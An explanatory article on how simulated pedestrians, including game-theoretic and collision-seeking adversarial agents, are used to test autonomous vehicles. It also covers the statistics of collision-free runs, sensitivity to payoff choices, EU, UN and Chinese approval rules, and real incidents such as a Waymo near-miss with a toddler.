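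In one of Tian and colleagues' failure cases, the AV stops in a roundabout for a car that is still some way off. A level-2 driver on its left expects the AV to use the gap, doesn't slow down and hits it. The researchers conclude that yielding at a longer distance is not always safer. This is plausible, since drivers do run into cars that stop unexpectedly. But the simulated drivers decide again every quarter of a second without ever revising their beliefs about how the others reason. A real driver might have seen the AV slowing and braked. Letting simulated drivers decide repeatedly doesn't remove this kind of artefact unless they can also update their beliefs.

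### Agents trained to cause collisions

Some testers deliberately use an implausible pedestrian. In *Using Collision Momentum in Deep Reinforcement Learning based Adversarial Pedestrian Modeling*, Chen, Yurtsever and colleagues (2023) trained one to be hit as hard as possible. The agent earns a reward for approaching the car, loses points for moving away and gets a large bonus that grows with the force of the impact. It can change direction every 0.05 seconds.

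The car drives straight ahead at 7 metres per second and brakes only when the pedestrian is on the road and within 10 metres. Braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 9.8 metres to stop, so it can just stop in time for someone who is already on the road. The agent learned to stay on the pavement until the car was too close to stop, then turn at the last moment to meet it head-on. The agent's momentum changed by 474 kilogram metres per second on average, compared with 376 for a social force pedestrian drawn towards the car and 286 for an agent rewarded only for colliding.

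The first part of this behaviour shows that the controller ignores people who are about to step off the pavement. This is a real weakness, because a child could behave the same way by accident. The developer learns almost nothing about ordinary pedestrians from the final turn towards the car. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* found that another simulated pedestrian designed to be hit reproduced none of the ten documented crossing behaviours.

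Tuning an AV until it never hits such an agent would make it nearly useless in a city. Suppose the agent stands a metre from the side of the car's path and steps out at 2 metres per second just as the car arrives. The agent enters the path half a second later. If the AV reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it can lose only 1 metre per second in that time. To be able to stop, it would have to pass everyone near the kerb at no more than 1 metre per second, or 3.6 kilometres per hour.

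Several options lie between this extreme and an ordinary pedestrian. In *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025), the tester sets how aggressive the opposing vehicle is. At low settings the vehicle loses reward for a collision, and at high settings it gains reward for one. The tester can raise the setting step by step to find where the AV starts to fail. The most advanced pedestrian in *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learns to cross as quickly as possible without being hit. It may still find weaknesses in the AV, but only ones that someone in a hurry would have a reason to exploit. *Generating Scenarios with Diverse Pedestrian Behaviors for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2022), by Priisalu, Pirinen and colleagues, also generates dangerous scenarios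 automatically, using varied pedestrian behaviour instead of simple heuristics.

Agents that seek collisions are best for finding faults such as the 10-metre rule. Plausible pedestrians are better for tuning the AV, because the tuned AV has to suit the people it will meet. A developer can use both by fixing the faults that the collision-seeking agents expose and then checking that the AV still deals smoothly with ordinary pedestrians.

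That last check should eventually include real people. In *Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making* (Varga, Brand and colleagues, 2025), 25 participants crossed in front of a simulated AV and chose freely how to act. Participants tended to prefer the two controllers that estimated their intention over a conservative one. These two controllers generally finished the encounters faster, but they left smaller safety margins. A simulated pedestrian good enough for tuning should reproduce this trade-off between speed and safety margin with the same controllers.

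## Judging what the simulated encounters prove about safety

A manufacturer who puts simulated encounters into a safety case is claiming that the AV handled these encounters, that they resemble real ones, and that they cover what the AV will meet on the street. An assessor should ask for separate evidence for each claim, because a game model can support one but not another.

| Claim | Evidence needed | How a game model can fail |
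|---|---|---|
| The AV handled these encounters | Logs of every run, including discarded ones, with software versions and random seeds | The pedestrian waits or escapes so readily that the AV's mistakes never end in a crash |
| The encounters resemble real ones | A comparison of decisions, timing and gaps with recordings not used for fitting, at the speeds in the test | The payoffs come from slower traffic, or people treat an AV differently from a human driver |
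| They cover what will occur | Counts of how often each kind of encounter happens, and a search for kinds that nobody has listed | Pedestrians have only three actions and always pick the one that is best for themselves |

In GSFM, pedestrians almost always give way to a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour, so an AV that never brakes for them could pass thousands of encounters. An assessor can check for this by asking for the same runs with the AV's pedestrian detection switched off. If the AV still passes, the test doesn't show whether it brakes for pedestrians.

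### How many clean runs are enough

If the true collision rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent runs all end without a collision is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, this is roughly 3/*n*.

| Runs without a collision | Upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14%, or 1 in 7 |
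| 160 | 1.9%, or 1 in 54 |
| 1,000 | 0.3%, or 1 in 330 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If one run ends in a collision, the tester needs about 47,000 runs instead of 30,000 to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the developer then changes the AV, the count restarts because the earlier runs tested a different vehicle.

The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. In the Leeds tests, Wang and colleagues' 20 clean runs at each starting distance came from five simulated individuals. If each individual had behaved identically every time, there would be only five independent results and the upper limit would be 45%. The individuals did vary from run to run, so the upper limit is between 14% and 45%. GSFM's 2022 equations contain no randomness, so repeating the same start 30,000 times tests only the variation in the AV.

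A rate of one collision in 10,000 encounters would allow a collision every day in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis that each have ten such encounters a day. To limit the fleet to one collision a year, the rate would have to be below 1 in 3.65 million, and showing this takes about 11 million simulated encounters without a collision. A large simulation can run that many, but the result would apply only to pedestrians who behave like the modeled ones. If 1% of real pedestrians do something the model never produces, and the AV hits 5% of them, that adds 5 collisions per 10,000 encounters, which more runs of the same model would not reveal.

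The simulated collision rate also depends on the mix of encounters. Suppose the AV hits 2% of the pedestrians who meet it at short gaps and none of the others. If half the test runs use short gaps but only 5% of encounters on the street have them, the collision rate is 1% in the test and 0.1% on the street. The assessor therefore needs a separate collision rate for each kind of encounter, and street counts of each kind to weight those rates.

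How much collision-free runs prove also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe beforehand. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a system-safety mailing list, argues that asking how much safe driving adds to earlier confidence is more realistic than looking at accident-free miles alone. Suppose an AV collides in either 1 in 100,000 runs or 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 collision-free runs, an assessor who thought the two rates equally likely should still give the higher one a 5% chance. An assessor who was already 90% sure of the lower rate, for example after a careful design review, should give the higher one a 0.6% chance.

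### Rerunning a result with other payoffs

Whether the AV collides in simulation may depend on a payoff that nobody has measured well. In the earlier example, the elderly pedestrian steps out because the game predicts that the AV will yield. In the table, only the weight of the car's own speed in GSFM's payoffs changes.

| Weight of own speed | Car's payoff: continue | Car's payoff: decelerate | Pedestrian |
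|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 | 8 | Steps out |
| 11 (fitted value) | 5.5 | 8 | Steps out |
| 13 | 8.5 | 8 | Waits |
| 15 | 11.5 | 8 | Waits |

The pedestrian's decision changes at a weight of about 12.7, only 15% above the fitted value, and the recordings may not be precise enough to rule that weight out. If the AV failed to brake for her, that would be a fault in all four rows. A tester can therefore expose a fault with one plausible set of payoffs, but a claim about how often collisions happen has to hold for every plausible set.

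The crash penalty can change a collision rate far more. Suppose again that pedestrians' beliefs about how likely the AV is to yield are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With the payoffs used earlier for such pedestrians (including 0 when both sides slow down) but a crash penalty of *C*, a pedestrian steps out if she thinks the probability that the AV will yield is above (*C* + 3)/(*C* + 7). Suppose the AV fails to stop for 1% of the people who step out.

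| Crash penalty | She steps out if the probability is above | Share who step out | Collisions per 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76% | 24% | 24 |
| 100 | 96% | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.4 |

The AV is the same in every row. A manufacturer could cut the collision rate by a factor of about 60 just by raising the penalty, and would then meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. An assessor should therefore also ask what percentage of pedestrians who stepped out were hit, which is 1% in all three rows.

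A full check of this kind has five steps:

1. **List every number that affects the pedestrian's decision**, including those the modeller set by judgement. Refitting the model to resampled scenes gives a range for the fitted numbers. The others need a range wide enough to satisfy a sceptic.
2. **Change one number at a time**, with the same starting positions and random seeds, to find the ones that matter.
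3. **Change the important ones together.** Draw a few hundred complete sets and run the AV against each, because two changes that are harmless separately may cause a collision together.
4. **Report the worst plausible result**, and the values at which the AV goes from passing to failing.
5. **Repeat the test with another kind of pedestrian model**, since no choice of payoffs can add an action that the game lacks.

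The Leeds search shows why a handful of parameter sets is not enough. Eight of its 100 simulated individuals produced a critical encounter, and a tester who picked five of the 100 at random would have had about a 65% chance of missing all eight.

### What regulators require

EU law already requires much of this. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, and Part 4 of its Annex III sets the conditions for using simulation as evidence. Several of them bear directly on a simulated pedestrian:

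- The manufacturer must find the parameters that affect the results most, by means of a sensitivity analysis.
- Parameters that the manufacturer cannot determine exactly need a distribution or a confidence interval.
- The manufacturer must estimate the uncertainty that comes from the modelling assumptions, for example by comparing different kinds of model where possible.
- For models with random elements, the manufacturer must report the variance and be able to repeat any run exactly.
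- Depending on how uncertain the results are, the manufacturer must add safety margins.

GSFM as published would not meet these conditions, because its weights have no confidence intervals. Under the rules, the manufacturer also sets the required accuracy and has to justify it. The manufacturer can validate road-user interaction separately or validate the whole system instead, so an assessor may have to ask specifically for evidence about the pedestrians.

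Part 4 does not name a particular model of how pedestrians or other people behave, game-based or otherwise. A manufacturer can use a game-based model but has to show that it is credible. The pedestrian in the physical tests can be much simpler. In one parking test, a dummy emerges from behind an obstruction and crosses at 5 kilometres per hour. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment in force since 24 March 2026, left Part 4 unchanged. It began to lift the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for each type of vehicle, but only for automated valet parking.

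The UN rules adopted in June 2026 come in two forms, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, while a Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Each country decides whether to turn the template into national law. The start date of January 2027 comes from an AI-generated summary on The Straits Times' page, whereas UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. The two dates may refer to the two instruments.

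A session report in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that the UN drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict tests with pass marks. The US road-safety regulator's notice on the draft, NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), does not mention game-theoretic pedestrian models, and neither does UN News' account. More detail should come from a guidance document, which covers the credibility of simulation without adding obligations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) records that the UN forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, reports a November proposal for at least two rounds of amendments to the rules themselves, with the last drafts due by January 2029.

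The UN rules require an AV to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Under the EU rules, a risk is similarly unreasonable if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. To apply either standard in simulation, a tester needs to model a human driver as well as the pedestrian. *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, 2026) describes one such model, ReD, which Waymo likens to a behavioural crash dummy. Running the same simulated pedestrians against the AV and the virtual driver cancels some errors in the pedestrian model, but not all. For example, if real people step out in front of AVs more often than in front of human drivers, using identical pedestrians for both will favour the AV.

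China published its mandatory standard for automated driving systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027 (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). It covers passenger and goods vehicles at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where nobody needs to take over within set conditions. Manufacturers must carry out simulation, field and road tests during development (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). The standard includes an assessment of the safety case as well as conformity tests (IGARR, *China*, 2026) and introduces standardised test scenarios (王, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*, 2026).

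Chinese researchers are still working out how to judge whether a simulation is credible enough to use in approving automated vehicles. *面向自动驾驶产品准入的仿真可信度评估体系* (张, 吕 and colleagues, 2026) proposes an assessment in four parts: management, analysis, verification and validation.

### Simulated miles and the coverage problem

Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2007, doubts that these simulations can yet show that a robotaxi is safe. 肖 (2026), in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, interviewed him in October for the business news outlet Yicai. When asked about American companies that advertise 10 or 11 billion simulated miles without an accident, he called the claim technically meaningless. He argued that simulated miles are meaningful only if the company links them to real ones and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration.

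Sifakis's deeper objection is that nobody has a theory of coverage for AVs, meaning a way to show that the tests include every dangerous situation. With conventional software, engineers can check, for example, that their tests have run every branch of a program, but they have no comparable list of what can happen on a street. Sifakis estimates that driving involves about 15 manoeuvres. Engineers can verify these one by one, but they must also verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 sequences of two and 3,375 sequences of three, even without pedestrians.

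With a game model, a tester can list the six combinations of actions for one car and one pedestrian, divide them into five bands of speed and five of distance, and separate right predictions about the AV from wrong ones. That makes 300 kinds of encounter, and the tester can check that the AV has met each of them. This helps find gaps in a test plan, but it doesn't show that the tests cover what happens on real streets. China's standardised scenarios have the same limitation. Sifakis still prefers the Chinese approach of rules and compliance tests to the American practice of letting manufacturers publish their own statistics. He is also chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Cao Cao Mobility, a Chinese company that plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030, so he has a stake in how the industry proves safety.

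Developers had answered a similar objection eight months earlier. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the safety researcher Philip Koopman asked where the ground truth was when "AI [is] talking to AI". Waymo pointed to its record over 127 million miles with passengers and no human driver. Citing its own peer-reviewed research, it reported about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, and about a thirteenth as many crashes that injured pedestrians. Waabi, another developer, cited a "realism score" of 99.7%, based on tests comparing how its AV drives in simulation and in the real world.

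Waymo's answer is the better one because its evidence involves real pedestrians, not modeled ones. But that evidence comes from the road, so it doesn't show that simulated miles prove anything. It also applies only to the streets and software versions that produced it, and even 127 million miles are few for measuring the rarest outcomes. If nobody had died in that distance, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate would be about one per 42 million miles. Waabi's score supports the realism of the simulated vehicle, but an AV can drive identically in simulation and on the road while the simulated pedestrians make choices that real ones would not. Neither company offered a theory of coverage, so Sifakis's main objection remains unanswered. That objection rules out a proof that an AV is safe in every situation, but not the narrower claim that it has a lower injury rate than human drivers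 on known streets.

### A toddler in the crosswalk

Simulated tests in which every pedestrian is a rational adult leave out encounters like one in San Francisco in late August 2026. Maxwell (2026), in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler*, reports that Ben Fisher was crossing a street with his two-year-old daughter when she fell. Fisher says a Waymo that had been waiting at a stop sign was just starting to move into the intersection. He rushed forward and put himself and her stroller between the car and the child. The car stopped about 4 metres away, and nobody was hurt. Waymo says that its sensors had detected the pedestrians and that the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it.

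The girl fell, and a payoff matrix can't produce a fall because falling isn't a choice like continuing, decelerating or deviating. GSFM could represent her only as someone who decided to stop, and its simulated pedestrians don't stop in the middle of the road when a car has given way. A tester has to add falls separately, at a rate taken from observation. Pedestrians can also end up in front of a car involuntarily in other ways. Maxwell recalls a 2023 case in which a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which struck and dragged her.

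Fisher did make a choice, but GSFM's payoffs would predict the opposite one, because an adult in the model who expects the car to continue keeps out of its way. To reproduce what he did, the model would have to include his daughter's safety in his payoffs and value it above his own. It would also need separate actions for people crossing together. Even in Ahmed and colleagues' model, where groups can split up, no pedestrian turns back to protect another member.

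Fisher's beliefs also mattered. The car signalled that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he did not wait to see whether it would stop. A simulated adult who trusts such signals would have stayed where he was. If Waymo's account is right, the AV handled the encounter correctly and a frightened parent still ran in front of it, but if Fisher's is right, the car was moving towards a child on the ground. The news report does not establish which account is right, but a tester can simulate both by varying when the child falls and when the parent moves.

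Nobody could have used a test set to estimate how often this happens, so some of the coverage has to come from driving on the road after approval. The EU rules require manufacturers to report newly identified safety-relevant scenarios every year, and within a month if they had to change the vehicle to remove a significant and unreasonable risk.
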